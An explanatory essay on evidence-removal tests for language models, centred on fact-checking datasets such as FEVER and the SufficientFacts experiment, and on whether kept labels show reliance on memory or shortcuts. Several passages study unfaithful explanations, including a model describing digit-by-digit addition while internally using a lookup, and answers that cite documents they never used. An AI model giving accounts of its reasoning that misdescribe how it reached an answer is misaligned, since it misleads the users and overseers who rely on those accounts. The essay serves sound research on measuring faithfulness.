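# What it shows when a language model keeps its answer after essential evidence is removed

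## The evidence-removal test and the argument built on it

Evidence removal tests whether a language model relies on the evidence that comes with a question. A researcher records the model's answer, deletes part of the evidence, asks the same question again and compares the two answers. Language models learn to continue or classify text by training on very large collections of it, so a correct answer may come from the evidence or from something the model picked up in training, and the answer looks the same either way.

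Two outcomes of the test look like faults. The model may keep its answer even though people judge that nobody could reach it without the deleted part, or it may report missing information even though the deleted part was irrelevant to the question. The first outcome has led researchers to suspect that models answer from memory or superficial patterns, and that the reasons they write down did not produce the answer. That inference has several steps, and experiments can test each of them.

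Many of the experiments concern automated fact-checking. A fact-checking model receives a claim and some evidence and returns the label SUPPORTS, REFUTES, or not enough information (NEI). *FEVER* (Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues, 2018) introduced a dataset of 185,445 claims labelled this way. Human annotators checked each claim against Wikipedia and, if they chose SUPPORTS or REFUTES, recorded the sentences that justified the label. Those sentences alone had to give them strong reason to believe or disbelieve the claim, without relying on their own knowledge of the world. For example, a sentence describing Shakira as a Colombian singer was not enough to refute "Shakira is Canadian", because people can hold two citizenships. Annotators were to choose NEI unless the text included something more explicit, such as a statement that she had been refused Canadian citizenship.

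That rule describes the reader a removal test needs, one who understands the language but takes every fact from the supplied text. NEI has a slightly different meaning in a removal test, where it means that the supplied evidence doesn't settle the claim, even if something else in Wikipedia does. In FEVER it means that nothing in Wikipedia settles the claim.

### One claim and three versions of its evidence

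*Fact Checking with Insufficient Evidence* (Atanasova, Simonsen and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the deletion of part of a date with a claim and evidence pair from FEVER. The claim is "Colombiana was released 1st October 2001". The evidence is "Colombiana is a French action film from 1st October 2011", and the label is REFUTES. A reader who uses only this text takes "from" to introduce the release date, sees that 2011 differs from the claim's 2001, and answers REFUTES.

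Deleting the year leaves the evidence "Colombiana is a French action film from 1st October". The day and month match the claim, and no year remains to contradict it. The film could have come out in 2001 or any other year, so the confined reader should answer NEI.

If "French action" is deleted instead, the evidence becomes "Colombiana is a film from 1st October 2011". This removes the film's nationality and genre, which the claim doesn't mention, so the right answer is still REFUTES. Deleting only "1st October" wouldn't change the answer either, because the two years would still conflict.

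The year is essential information, meaning that human annotators say the label can no longer be decided without it. The uncut sentence is sufficient evidence because a reader can decide the label from it alone. Sufficient evidence can contain many details that are not essential, and a detail stops being essential once another sentence repeats it. *Evaluating Interactive Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026), a benchmark built on games, directly tests this distinction. A model receives enough observations to derive the answer and has to identify the redundant ones. The benchmark measures how many observations the model judges removable and whether the remaining ones still support the correct answer.

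For the Colombiana claim, the two deletions and the two answers of interest combine as follows.

| | Model keeps REFUTES | Model switches to NEI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Essential part removed ("2011") | Error: missed insufficiency | Correct |
| Irrelevant part removed ("French action") | Correct | Error: false insufficiency |

Missed insufficiency means keeping the original label after essential information is removed. False insufficiency means declaring information missing when the removed part was irrelevant or the remaining text repeats it. The table omits the case where a model switches to SUPPORTS, which could plausibly happen after the year is deleted because the remaining day and month agree with the claim.

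The same expectations apply outside fact-checking. *Learning Which Evidence-Seeking Decisions Matter* (2026) describes tests on language agents, which are models that look for evidence before they answer. An agent should keep a supported answer when the evidence is paraphrased or irrelevant text is inserted, but it should change its answer or decline when the support is deleted. In one case, the agent must say where the founder of Cedar Museum was born. With the full evidence, both systems in the comparison answer "Bellhaven". The edit leaves only the founder's name, Mara Lin, so the correct response is that the evidence no longer establishes where she was born.

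A response like that is an abstention. *Know Your Limits* (Wen, Yao and colleagues, 2024) defines abstention as refusing to answer a query and treats it as a spectrum, with partial forms in which a model says that it cannot answer and then guesses. In a fact-checking test, a model abstains by choosing the NEI label. When a model answers in free text, somebody has to decide which responses count as abstentions. *AbstentionBench* (2025) tells its automatic judge to count "I don't know", other expressions of high uncertainty, and objections to the question itself, but not direct answers without sufficient caveats. A model that replied "the evidence gives no year" to the shortened Colombiana sentence would have abstained, even without using the NEI label.

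Researchers also have to choose how much to delete. *Load-Bearing Context* (2026) contrasts two designs for linguistic puzzles. Deleting the whole context also removes the intended reasoning task, so a correct answer can only come from memorised knowledge. Deleting one load-bearing example leaves the task in place, but the model may lack the information it needs to finish it. Complete deletion is close to a partial-input baseline, which is a model trained or prompted with only part of the input, such as the claim without the evidence. A full-input model receives all the input intended for the task.

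### Shortcuts, remembered facts and reported reasons

A shortcut is a feature that predicts the label in the data without being a reason for it. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) describes image classifiers that recognise cows in front of grass but fail when the cow stands somewhere else. It also describes a pneumonia detector that had learned to identify the hospital an X-ray scan came from, for instance from a metal token visible on the scan. By combining this with each hospital's pneumonia rate, the detector made reasonably good predictions although it had learned little about pneumonia. Ordinary accuracy scores did not expose these shortcuts because both systems did well on test data that resembled their training data.

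If most training claims containing an exact calendar date were false, a model could learn to answer REFUTES whenever a claim contains such a date. With this shortcut, it would get the Colombiana claim right without comparing 2001 with 2011.

Parametric knowledge consists of the facts that a model absorbed in training and can use without being shown them. The film came out in July 2011, and a model that retained this could refute the claim without any evidence. The release year is a valid reason to reject the claim, so this is not a shortcut, but the task rules out using knowledge from training. Deng, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Evidence-Grounded Fact-Checking in LLMs via Multi-Round Evidence Ablation*, set up one condition in which the model has a document and an instruction to verify the claim "strictly against the provided evidence", and another in which it has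 only the claim and an instruction to use general knowledge.

A model is brittle if it changes its answer when something irrelevant changes. False insufficiency fits this description, because the model drops its verdict on the release date when the words "French action" are removed. Missed insufficiency is nearly the opposite, since the model keeps its answer when it should change it. Shortcuts and brittleness still often occur together, because a rule that depends on grass fails when the grass is gone.

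The remaining term is "faithful." A model's explanation of its own answer is faithful if it correctly reports what produced that answer. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, separate this from plausibility, which is how convincing people find an explanation. They recommend treating faithfulness as a matter of degree, since any explanation of a complicated process leaves something out. "The evidence has 2011 and the claim has 2001, so the claim is false" is a highly plausible explanation for the Colombiana verdict, but how faithful it is depends on what happened inside the model.

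*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) recounts an example of the gap from Lindsey and colleagues, who traced how the model Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. They found internal features that performed addition and others that worked like a lookup table for sums of a number near 36 and a number near 60. When they asked the model how it got the answer, it described adding digit by digit and carrying, but did not mention the lookup. However, omission alone may be a less serious fault than misreporting. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that written reasoning that never mentions a cue can be incomplete without being unfaithful.

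Deleting evidence can help test whether an explanation is faithful, because an explanation implies predictions about the model's answers that researchers can check. Some methods mark the parts of an input that supposedly mattered most to a model. Jacovi and Goldberg treat these markings as claims and describe a test in which researchers erase the marked parts and expect the decision to change. The training method in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) applies similar logic to written reasoning. A simulator reads the model's explanation and must predict how the model would answer a slightly different question, such as one with evidence added or removed. If the Colombiana model really answered REFUTES because the sentence contains 2011, a reader of its explanation should be able to predict that the verdict will change when the year is removed.

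Shortcuts and unfaithful explanations are faults that can occur separately. Suppose the model with the calendar-date rule writes, "Claims with an exact release date are usually false, so I answer REFUTES." The rule is a shortcut, but the explanation is faithful. Now suppose another model answers from a real fact about the film that it learned in training and never uses the evidence, but writes, "The evidence gives 2011, so the claim is false." This model has taken no shortcut, but its explanation is wrong about where the fact came from.

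*Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (2024) describes a real-world counterpart to the second model among systems that retrieve and cite documents. A system asked for the capital of Germany may answer from its training and then cite a document that agrees. The citation is correct because the document supports the answer, but the answer did not depend on the document. *NeuroFaith* (2025), which compares models' explanations with their internal states, likewise separates shortcut learning from deceptive or hallucinated explanations.

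A model's written explanation can also contradict its answer. Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?*, report a FEVER claim that Labor Day is incapable of honouring workers' contributions. The model had the sentence that contradicts the claim, and its written reasoning concluded that the claim was refuted, but it entered *supported* in the verdict field, so that reasoning did not produce the verdict. A program that checks verdicts then found no supporting passage and changed the label to NEI (not enough information), even though the system had the complete evidence.

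### The argument in six steps

If a researcher deletes the year, the model with the calendar-date rule and the model with memorized information about the film will both still answer REFUTES. The argument that keeping the same label shows unfaithful reasoning runs as follows.

1. People judge the removed part necessary. Annotators who read the claim beside "a French action film from 1st October" say that they can no longer decide it.

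2. What remains does not settle the label. This is a statement about the text, where the first step was about people's judgement of it. No words left in the sentence determine the year.

3. The researchers told the model to use only the evidence, and it could say that information was missing. The instruction that Deng and colleagues give is of this kind, and NEI is among the labels open to the model.

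4. It kept the label, so the label came from elsewhere. Deng and colleagues expect a verifier that depends on its evidence to switch to NEI once that evidence is gone, and they attribute kept labels to parametric knowledge. Atanasova and colleagues allow for either world knowledge or patterns in the claims.

5. It handles the full input in the same way. Whatever produced REFUTES for the shortened Colombiana sentence also produced it for the complete one, where the year was there to be read.

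6. So its answer on the full input does not rest on the evidence it appears, or claims, to use.

The last step leads to a weaker or a stronger conclusion, depending on what the model outputs. If a fact-checking model returns only a label, the conclusion is only that the label did not come from the evidence an observer would naturally credit. Other models also cite sentences or write out their reasons. If such a model explains its verdict on the complete sentence by pointing to "2011", the conclusion is that the explanation is unfaithful, meaning that it misdescribes how the model reached its verdict. Deng and colleagues test something close to this second case, because they delete the sentences that the model cited for its verdict. They conclude that the off-the-shelf models in their experiments rely more on parametric knowledge than on the evidence provided.

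## The SufficientFacts experiment

The Colombiana claim comes from the first study to measure both errors against human judgement. Atanasova and colleagues removed parts of the evidence in three fact-checking datasets, recorded when three models switched to NEI, and asked people whether the remaining text was still enough to judge each claim. They released the annotated examples as the SufficientFacts dataset.

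The experiment used BERT, RoBERTa and ALBERT, which are small, outdated language models. The researchers trained each one further on pairs of claims and evidence, so that it would sort the pairs into a dataset's labels. These classifiers return a label without reasons, so the experiment can't test whether an explanation is faithful. The models also learned when to answer NEI from labelled examples, not instructions, and nobody told them to set aside prior knowledge, so step 3 of the argument holds only in part.

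Their error rates don't apply to the language models that Deng and colleagues, among others, have since tested with evidence withheld, but researchers still use the annotated data. *COMMUNITYNOTES* (2025), which studies what makes fact-checking explanations helpful, used SufficientFacts to test whether a predictor of helpfulness could also recognise insufficient evidence.

### Three datasets and eight kinds of deletion

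The claims came from FEVER, VitaminC and HoVer. In FEVER, the evidence for 87% of claims is a single sentence. The claim writers worked from Wikipedia sentences, so claims and evidence share many words. The overlap averages 69% for supported claims, 59% for refuted ones and 54% for NEI. A model could therefore learn the shortcut of answering SUPPORTS whenever the overlap is high.

VitaminC makes that shortcut less useful. Its creators collected factual edits to Wikipedia and had annotators write claims that one version of a sentence supports and the other refutes. If an edit added or removed a fact, the annotators also wrote claims that the text couldn't settle. They were told to avoid reusing the words of the evidence. Small differences in the evidence determine the label, so a model trained on these pairs has to attend to them.

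HoVer's claims need between two and four sentences from different Wikipedia articles. To check one claim about the band behind the single "Reason Is Treason", a reader has to learn from one article that the band is Kasabian and from another that Kasabian formed in Leicester. HoVer has only two labels, SUPPORTED and NOT SUPPORTED, and the second covers both refuted claims and claims with too little evidence. When a model switches to NOT SUPPORTED after evidence is deleted, the switch could mean either that it found something missing or that it took the remaining text to contradict the claim.

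For all three datasets, the researchers gave the models evidence that human annotators had marked as correct, so a failed document search can't explain a wrong label. They then deleted either a whole sentence or a grammatically optional part of one. VitaminC's evidence is always a single sentence, so there they deleted only parts of sentences. The table lists the eight kinds of text they deleted, each with a FEVER claim and an example from that claim's evidence.

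| Kind of deletion | Claim | Example in the evidence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Whole sentence | The Endless River is an album by a band formed in 1967. | "Pink Floyd were founded in 1965 by students" |
| Prepositional phrase | Uranium-235 was discovered by Arthur Jeffrey Dempster in 2005. | "in 1935" |
| Noun modifier | Vedam is a drama film. | "drama" in "Indian drama film" |
| Adjective modifier | Christa McAuliffe taught social studies. | "social" in "social studies teacher" |
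| Adverb modifier | Richard Rutowski heavily revised the screenplay for Natural Born Killers. | "heavily" |
| Number modifier | Being sentenced to federal prison is something that happened to Efraim Diveroli. | "four" in "four years in federal prison" |
| Date modifier | Colombiana was released 1st October 2001. | "2011" in "1st October 2011" |
| Subordinate clause | North Vietnam existed from 1945 to 1978. | "which existed from 1945 to 1976" |

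To find these parts automatically, one program tagged each word's part of speech, another worked out the sentence's grammatical structure, and two search patterns picked out dates. *Accountable and Explainable Methods for Complex Reasoning over Text* (Atanasova, 2022), the doctoral thesis that reprints the study, lists the parts removed from dates as the day, the day and month, the year, or the year and day.

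The parts are optional only grammatically. "Vedam is an Indian film" is a complete sentence, but it no longer establishes that Vedam is a drama. The researchers kept the sentences fluent because a classifier might react to broken grammar, and they wanted a change of label to reflect the missing information. They decided against replacing words with vaguer ones because a new word could itself affect the prediction. They also tried to avoid cuts that would turn supporting evidence into refuting evidence or the reverse. Pronouns caused little trouble because the Wikipedia page title always preceded the sentence and identified the person or thing.

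### Choosing and annotating the items

Atanasova and colleagues used only test items that all three models had labelled correctly with the full evidence. If a model is wrong to begin with, its answer after the deletion doesn't show whether it has lost something it needed. However, this filter may favour claims that a model can get right without reading the evidence.

The researchers then sorted the shortened items by the models' responses. In one group, all three models still treated the evidence as sufficient. In another, all three answered NEI (or NOT SUPPORTED for HoVer), and in the third, they disagreed. Each group received 1,000 items, 200 from each of five sources: whole-sentence deletions in FEVER and HoVer, and smaller deletions in all three datasets. *Dataset Card for sufficient_facts*, the documentation for the public release, lists only 2,600 of these 3,000 items, with 400 whole-sentence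 items each for FEVER and HoVer instead of the published 600.

Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks, judged the items after passing a qualification test of nine examples. They could answer that the remaining evidence was not enough, that it was enough because the removed part was irrelevant, or that it was enough because the remaining text repeated the removed part. As in FEVER, they had to answer without using their own knowledge. Mistakes in the qualification test suggest that this was one of the hardest parts of the job.

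Three workers judged each item, and the majority decided. Their agreement was 0.81 on Fleiss' kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. HoVer and FEVER reported 0.63 and 0.68 for the related task of labelling claims. The workers applied the instructions in much the same way, but high agreement can't show that the instructions define sufficiency correctly.

The workers saw the removed words, marked in red, while the models saw only the remaining text. A worker who sees a red "2011" knows which contradiction has disappeared. The workers were therefore judging the effect of a deletion, and people who saw only the shortened text might have judged some items differently.

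The three answer options also don't cover a removed detail that is relevant and unrepeated but not essential. Workers were to choose "not enough" when the removed information was relevant and the remaining text didn't repeat it. Suppose the evidence had dated Colombiana to 3rd July 2011. Deleting "3rd July" removes one conflict with the claim's date of 1st October 2001, and no other words repeat it, but 2011 still refutes the claim. A worker who followed the definitions closely would have chosen "not enough" anyway. The published figures don't show how often this happened.

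### What the models missed

The counts compare the models' joint response with the majority verdict of the annotators.

| Response of the three models | Annotators: not enough | Annotators: enough, removed part irrelevant | Annotators: enough, removed part repeated |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All find the evidence sufficient | 430 | 524 | 46 |
| All find it insufficient | 972 | 18 | 10 |
| They disagree | 823 | 150 | 27 |

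Annotators judged the shortened evidence insufficient in 430 of the 1,000 cases where all three models treated it as sufficient. They disagreed with the models in only 28 of the 1,000 cases where all three found it insufficient. In this sample, the models were therefore nearly always right when they agreed that information was missing, but a unanimous verdict of SUPPORTS or REFUTES was not a reliable sign that the evidence was sufficient.

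The figure of 28 understates how often individual models wrongly reported missing information. At least one model made this error in each of the 177 disputed cases where annotators found the evidence sufficient. At least one model also failed to detect missing information in each of the 823 disputed cases where annotators found the evidence insufficient.

Most of the unanimous misses came from deleting whole sentences. Of the 400 whole-sentence items that all three models treated as sufficient, annotators judged 275 insufficient, compared with 155 of the 600 items with smaller deletions. The share was highest in HoVer, at 156 of 200. Atanasova and colleagues suggest that the models struggled to combine facts from several sentences. But annotators also judged whole sentences essential more often, which would raise the share of misses even if the models were equally good at detecting both kinds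 of deletion. Whole-sentence deletions in FEVER also produced 22 of the 28 unanimous false alarms. HoVer produced the other 6, and VitaminC none.

The models may not have kept the original label in all 430 cases, because any verdict other than NEI counted as finding the evidence sufficient. One item concerns the claim that Atlantic Records originally released Celine Dion's album *Unison*. The full evidence says that Columbia Records released it, so the label was REFUTES. Deleting "by Columbia Records" left only the release date. The dataset card lists this item among those that all three models found sufficient, but the paper's error analysis gives BERT's answer as SUPPORTS, so BERT apparently reversed its verdict. The researchers don't report how many of the 430 cases involve such a reversal.

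### Why the counts are not error rates

Among the cases where the models failed to react to a deletion, the deleted information was essential in 43%. This is different from the rate at which the models overlook missing evidence, which is the share of all essential deletions that they failed to react to. Calculating that rate from the 43% requires knowing how common each response was before the researchers filled the groups equally, and they don't report this.

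The three models' joint error rates depend heavily on how often they agree that the evidence is sufficient or insufficient. In a hypothetical set of 10,000 deletions, suppose they agree that it is sufficient in 8,000 cases, agree that it is insufficient in 1,000 and disagree in 1,000. If annotators judged each group as they did in the experiment, all three models would miss 3,440 of 5,235 essential deletions, or 66%. If the models instead agreed that the evidence was sufficient in only 1,000 cases and insufficient in 8,000, they would all miss 430 of 9,029, or about 5%, but their unanimous false alarms would rise from 0.6% to 23% of harmless deletions. Both sets of rates are compatible with the published counts.

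The experiment shows that both errors occur and that a unanimous NEI was the more trustworthy response in a balanced sample. It can't show which error is more common in ordinary use. Atanasova and colleagues add that the shortened evidence may differ from anything in the training data, which would make SufficientFacts a somewhat adversarial test.

The counts are also limited by HoVer's use of one label for both refuted claims and claims with insufficient evidence. HoVer's items in SufficientFacts began as supported claims, so a model that still answers SUPPORTED after essential evidence is removed is wrong whichever meaning the label has. But 394 of the 972 correct reports of insufficiency come from HoVer, and a model could have been marked correct on those items after wrongly concluding that the evidence refuted the claim.

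### Dates, adverbs and the readiness to answer NEI

Detection depended heavily on what was missing. The models recognised that the evidence was insufficient in 63% of cases when an essential date modifier was missing, but in only 21% when an essential adverb modifier was. Missing subordinate clauses were the second hardest to detect, and missing number modifiers the second easiest. These percentages come from the same balanced sample, so the difference between them is more informative than either figure alone.

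The table of examples suggests a reason for the low figure on adverbs. Removing "2011" from the Colombiana evidence leaves nothing that matches the year in the claim, while removing "heavily" from the other example still leaves evidence that Rutowski revised the screenplay. Some readers would probably accept that weaker sentence as support for the claim. If many adverb items were like this one, the figure is low partly because the annotators applied a stricter standard than people normally do, though the researchers did not test this explanation.

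Of the three models, ALBERT was the best at recognising insufficient evidence and BERT the worst. The order reversed on items where the evidence was still sufficient. Atanasova and colleagues attribute ALBERT's success to its pre-training, which included a task about the coherence of neighbouring sentences. That may be right, but part of the difference could be that ALBERT was more inclined to answer NEI. Annotators judged the deleted text essential in 2,225 of the 3,000 items, and a model that always answered NEI would be right on all 2,225.

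On HoVer, ordinary test scores predicted this behaviour poorly. The researchers scored models by macro F1, which balances false alarms against omissions for each label and then averages over the labels. ALBERT scored lowest of the three models on the normal HoVer test (76.9, against 80.8 for BERT and 83.4 for RoBERTa) but highest on the HoVer part of SufficientFacts (66.3, with BERT lowest at 58.2). All three would have scored 100 on those SufficientFacts items before the deletions.

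### Where the verdicts came from

Atanasova and colleagues suspect that the unanimous misses come from stored world knowledge and patterns in the claims, both of which would still be available to the models without any evidence. In their error analysis, they gave the models the SufficientFacts claims alone. On HoVer, BERT gave an answer other than NEI for 36% of items, RoBERTa for 23% and ALBERT for 14%. They conclude that models trained on HoVer learned to rely on features of the claim for some items.

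The HoVer result is hard to interpret because the merged label leaves only two options. Any answer other than "NEI" means SUPPORTED, and a model given no evidence must still choose one of them. The figures may therefore reflect a default preference for one label as well as cues in particular claims. BERT reported insufficient evidence least often, both when its evidence was shortened and when it had none.

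On FEVER and VitaminC, the models gave a verdict from the claim alone for fewer than 4% of items, far too few to account for the misses. FEVER contributed 1,200 items, of which 4% is 48, but it produced 170 of the unanimous misses. Each model must therefore have answered NEI to more than 120 of those claims without evidence, then given a verdict with the shortened evidence.

Something in the remaining text must have affected the verdict. This complicates step 4 of the argument, that a kept label came from somewhere other than the evidence. The missing part can't have produced the verdict on the shortened input, but the remaining evidence could have contributed to it. The claim-only check doesn't rule out stored knowledge, though, because an empty evidence field is an obvious cue for NEI, and a model might draw on its knowledge only when some text is present.

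In a separate test, the researchers replaced the evidence for each claim with evidence from another claim, choosing the text that shared the most words with the original claim. Before any retraining, the models answered NEI for 82% to 85% of FEVER claims and 70% to 81% of VitaminC claims. On HoVer they answered NOT SUPPORTED for 79% to 98%. Atanasova and colleagues point out that a model relying only on the claim or on shared words would do badly on this test. The test used the full test sets, so its scores are not directly comparable with those on SufficientFacts. Still, the models usually rejected irrelevant evidence but often accepted relevant evidence that was missing an essential part.

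Word overlap between claim and evidence may explain some of these failures. Among the items that the models labelled NEI, this overlap averaged 63% on FEVER and 61% on HoVer. After the retraining that the same paper proposes, the averages rose to 65% and 68%, while VitaminC showed no change. The researchers take the increases as a sign that high overlap had previously kept the models from answering NEI. The evidence is indirect, because it compares averages before and after retraining without varying the overlap itself, and the change on FEVER is small.

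The shortened evidence for *Unison* fits this explanation, since it still matches the claim's words "originally released". Other errors look more like the result of stored knowledge. RoBERTa answered REFUTES to the claim "The Times is a website" without any evidence, and the researchers suspect that it drew on facts from its training. But accurate knowledge can't explain every verdict, because RoBERTa also answered SUPPORTS to the claim that Jean-Jacques Dessalines, a leader of the Haitian Revolution, was born on 2 October 2017. The only evidence left was a sentence about his defeat of a French army, which gives no birth date and shares little with the claim beyond his name.

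## When a correct label may rightly survive removal

A careful person could sometimes be right to keep the label too. The first three steps of the argument rule this out only if the deleted part was necessary, the remaining text doesn't determine the label, and the model knew that it should use only that text and that it could report that evidence was missing.

### Four good reasons to keep a label

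The deleted fact may appear somewhere else in the evidence. If a second sentence also dated Colombiana to 2011, a reader could still find the year after it was deleted from the first. SufficientFacts has only 83 such items out of 3,000, probably because the evidence was a few encyclopedia sentences. Facts are repeated more often in longer documents. *One Fact, Many Places* (2026) examines tests that mask one region of a long visual document and check whether a model's answer changes. For 41–56% of the items in its analysis, masking the region listed as the evidence left the answer unchanged, but masking every copy of the fact changed it. Random masks of the same area changed far fewer answers (3.7–10.1%), so damage to the page doesn't explain the changes. One existing method, EVICT, masks the region that a model cites and withholds the answer if it stays the same. It can therefore withhold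 a correct answer when the fact also appears elsewhere.

The remaining text may also imply the deleted fact without stating it. Suppose another sentence said that the director made Colombiana after his 2008 film Transporter 3. A reader could still work out without "2011" that Colombiana didn't come out in 2001, so REFUTES would still be correct.

Sometimes the text makes a label probable without establishing it. Whether a reader should give that label depends on the question. A reader who is 70% sure that a claim is false can reasonably call it false when asked whether it is true, but should answer NEI when asked whether the text settles the matter. Fact-checking datasets such as FEVER use the second question, but a model given only the words "check this claim" could reasonably answer the first.

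Finally, the reasoner may already know the fact. *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes an ideal system as one that answers when the supplied text and its own parametric knowledge are together enough, and otherwise abstains or asks for more. A model that remembers the 2011 release should refute the shortened Colombiana claim by that standard, but answer NEI by the standard of SufficientFacts. The same output is right or wrong depending on the instructions, so step 3 has to be checked for each experiment.

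Joren and colleagues also measured how often models answer correctly without enough text. They took questions from three datasets, with documents for each, and had a language model sort the pairs by whether the documents were sufficient to answer the question. They did not delete any text. They then graded the answers of several models from 2024. By their summary, the leading models were right in 35–62% of the insufficient cases.

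The researchers read through those answers and found eight explanations. Some questions had only two possible answers, such as which of two bands has more members. Others needed a small inference. For example, one context described Mickey's Safari in Letterland as a video game and named a voice of Mickey Mouse, but didn't say that the game belonged to the Mickey Mouse series. In other cases the model supplied a missing fact, guessed the intended meaning of an ambiguous question, or carried out a long cross-referencing task. The model already knew some answers, and some cases were grading errors. The researchers believe that prior knowledge explains most of the correct answers. However, models still answered many questions correctly after the researchers excluded those the same models could answer without documents.

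The rate was much lower on a small, difficult, hand-labelled set. Of its 115 items, 52 had insufficient context, and the five models tested each answered between 4 and 12 of those correctly (8% to 23%). Both the questions and the labelling differed, so either or both could explain the gap. Still, no single background rate of legitimate correct answers applies to every test.

### Who decides what is essential

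Joren and colleagues define sufficiency without referring to the true answer. A question has sufficient context if and only if some answer is plausible given the information in the context. A plausible answer is of the right kind, such as a place for a question about a birthplace, but it may be false if the context is wrong.

On its own, this definition is too broad. Suppose the question is which country Ali lives in and the context is "Ali lives in Paris". France is a plausible answer, but Joren and colleagues call this context insufficient because Ali might live in Paris, Texas. They add that the context must distinguish between competing answers, and elsewhere they ask for a "definitive" answer. If the text also mentions that Ali took a train from Paris to Marseille, they count it as sufficient, since nobody can take a train from Texas to France.

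That last step uses knowledge of geography, which the annotators of FEVER and SufficientFacts had to leave out. A strict annotator could object that the text never states that Paris is in France. So if the evidence had originally read "Paris, France", deleting "France" could remove essential information under the strict standard, and a model that kept its answer would be making an error. If knowledge of geography is allowed, the deleted word could be redundant, and the model would be reasoning well.

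Joren and colleagues don't accept every inference that people find natural. "Bob's mother was born in New York" isn't enough to conclude that Bob was born there. It becomes enough if the context also says that his mother is Alice and that all of Alice's children were born in New York. Applying even a written definition takes judgement. Gemini 1.5 Pro, which did the sorting, matched the human labels on 93% of the 115 hand-labelled items and made about eight mistakes.

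People also disagree about sufficiency. SufficientFacts uses the majority judgment, so it treats a two-to-one split the same as a unanimous verdict. A rough calculation from the annotators' kappa and the overall shares of each answer suggests that they split this way on about one item in nine. On those items, a model that keeps the label agrees with one of the three annotators. If many of these items were among the 430 unanimous misses, there would be fewer clear misses. Researchers could account for this by reporting results separately for the items on which all annotators agreed.

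Some researchers rely on human rationales, the passages that annotators marked as justifying a label, instead of asking about deletions. A rationale shows one way to reach the label but doesn't rule out others, because an annotator who has found enough evidence has little reason to keep looking. Rationales are therefore a poor guide to which evidence is essential, as the copied facts in *One Fact, Many Places* illustrate. They are better suited to testing sufficiency, as Pavlíček and colleagues do. Their audit counts evidence as sufficient if it contains a complete set of the marked passages, though the models that judge it sometimes require more than the annotators did. For SufficientFacts, people judged directly whether they could do without the deleted text, which is closer to what step 1 needs.

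### When two sources are each enough

Even if the deleted part was essential to a reader who had only the text, the model may have had a second source for its answer. Philosophers call this overdetermination, where an effect has several causes, each sufficient by itself. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) uses a standard example in which Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle at the same moment and the bottle breaks. Either rock alone would have broken it. Removing one rock at a time would therefore show no difference, but it would be odd to conclude that neither rock broke the bottle.

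Evidence removal tests for what the philosopher David Lewis called causal dependence, which holds between two actual events if the second would not have happened without the first. Lewis took dependence to be sufficient for causation but not necessary, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001). *On Preemption and Overdetermination in Formal Theories of Causality* (2017) reports that, in standard usage, overdetermining causes are causes that are not necessary for the effects they contribute to.

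*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) reduces the problem to a tiny system. An input X is either 0 or 1. Two internal parts, A and B, each copy it, and the output is 1 if at least one of them is 1. When X is 1, setting just one of A and B to 0 leaves the output at 1. The output changes only if both are set to 0.

For the Colombiana claim, deleting "2011" removes the year from the evidence, but the model's memory of the film's release still yields REFUTES. Even so, the model may have used the year whenever the evidence included it. A decisive test would remove both the year and the memory, but deleting words from the prompt can't remove the memory.

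A related possibility is preemption, in which one cause acts and a backup stays idle. In the encyclopedia's example, two assassins take aim at a dictator, and the second will shoot only if the first does not. A model could likewise take the year from the evidence when it is there and from memory only when it is missing. Its answer would then rest on the evidence when the input is full but not when it is shortened. Step 5 of the argument would fail, because it assumes that the model handles both inputs in the same way.

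Mueller points out that researchers have found preemption inside language models, where some components take over when others are disabled. But by his account, nobody had demonstrated simultaneous overdetermination in large language models when he wrote. He argues that several causes of one output usually add up, so each has some measurable effect. This suggests checking the model's probabilities as well as its label. If deleting the year lowered the probability of REFUTES from 0.99 to 0.80, the label would stay the same, but the year would evidently have contributed.

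In practice this is of limited help. *Cited but Unused* (2026) tests how well such drops show whether a model's claims came from its documents or its training. The measure is AUROC, which is 0.5 for chance and 1 for perfect separation of the two groups. Across six models, removing one passage at a time scored between 0.541 and 0.667, and removing the entire context scored between 0.619 and 0.751. ContextCite, a more elaborate method that uses 64 random deletions for each claim, scored 0.507 on the only model for which the paper gives a figure. The paper's explanation is that a model can often produce the same value from the remaining passages or from memory, so the drop is small whichever source it had used.

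The same problem affects tests that delete steps from a model's written reasoning. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) acknowledges that if a model had several independent routes to an answer, its reasoning would seem to have no effect on the answer, even if the model used every route. With k such routes, deleting one step can disrupt at most 1/k of them.

Mueller recommends adding causes as well as removing them. For Colombiana, a researcher could replace "2011" with "2001" and see whether the model switches to SUPPORTS. If it does, the model uses the year when it is present, even if deleting the year left the answer unchanged. Atanasova and colleagues avoided replacements because the new word may have an effect of its own, but deletion can't show that a model uses a piece of evidence if another source leads it to the same answer.

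### When a guess is worth making

A reader asked for a best estimate still has to decide when to abstain. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses L points, and abstaining earns 0. If the reader's answer is right with probability p, its expected score is p − (1 − p)L, which is above 0 exactly when p is greater than L/(1 + L).

A reader might put the probability that the Colombiana claim is false at 0.7. If L, the penalty for a wrong answer, is 1, the threshold is 0.5 and the expected score for answering REFUTES is 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4, so the reader should answer. If L is 4, the threshold rises to 0.8 and the expected score falls to 0.7 − 1.2 = −0.5, so the reader should abstain, even though the evidence and the reader's beliefs are the same.

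*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) proposes stating this penalty in the prompt. The model would be told to answer only if it is more than t confident, because a mistake loses t/(1 − t) points. This is the same rule, with L equal to t/(1 − t). (At t = 0.75 the penalty is 3, though the preprint gives it as 2.) The paper objects that ordinary benchmarks set L to 0. Nine of the ten it reviews give no credit for "I don't know", so a guess with any chance of being right has a higher expected score.

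Fact-checking tests with a "not enough information" (NEI) label work differently because they give full credit for NEI when the evidence falls short. But a model tuned to do well on the usual benchmarks may still guess on these tests.

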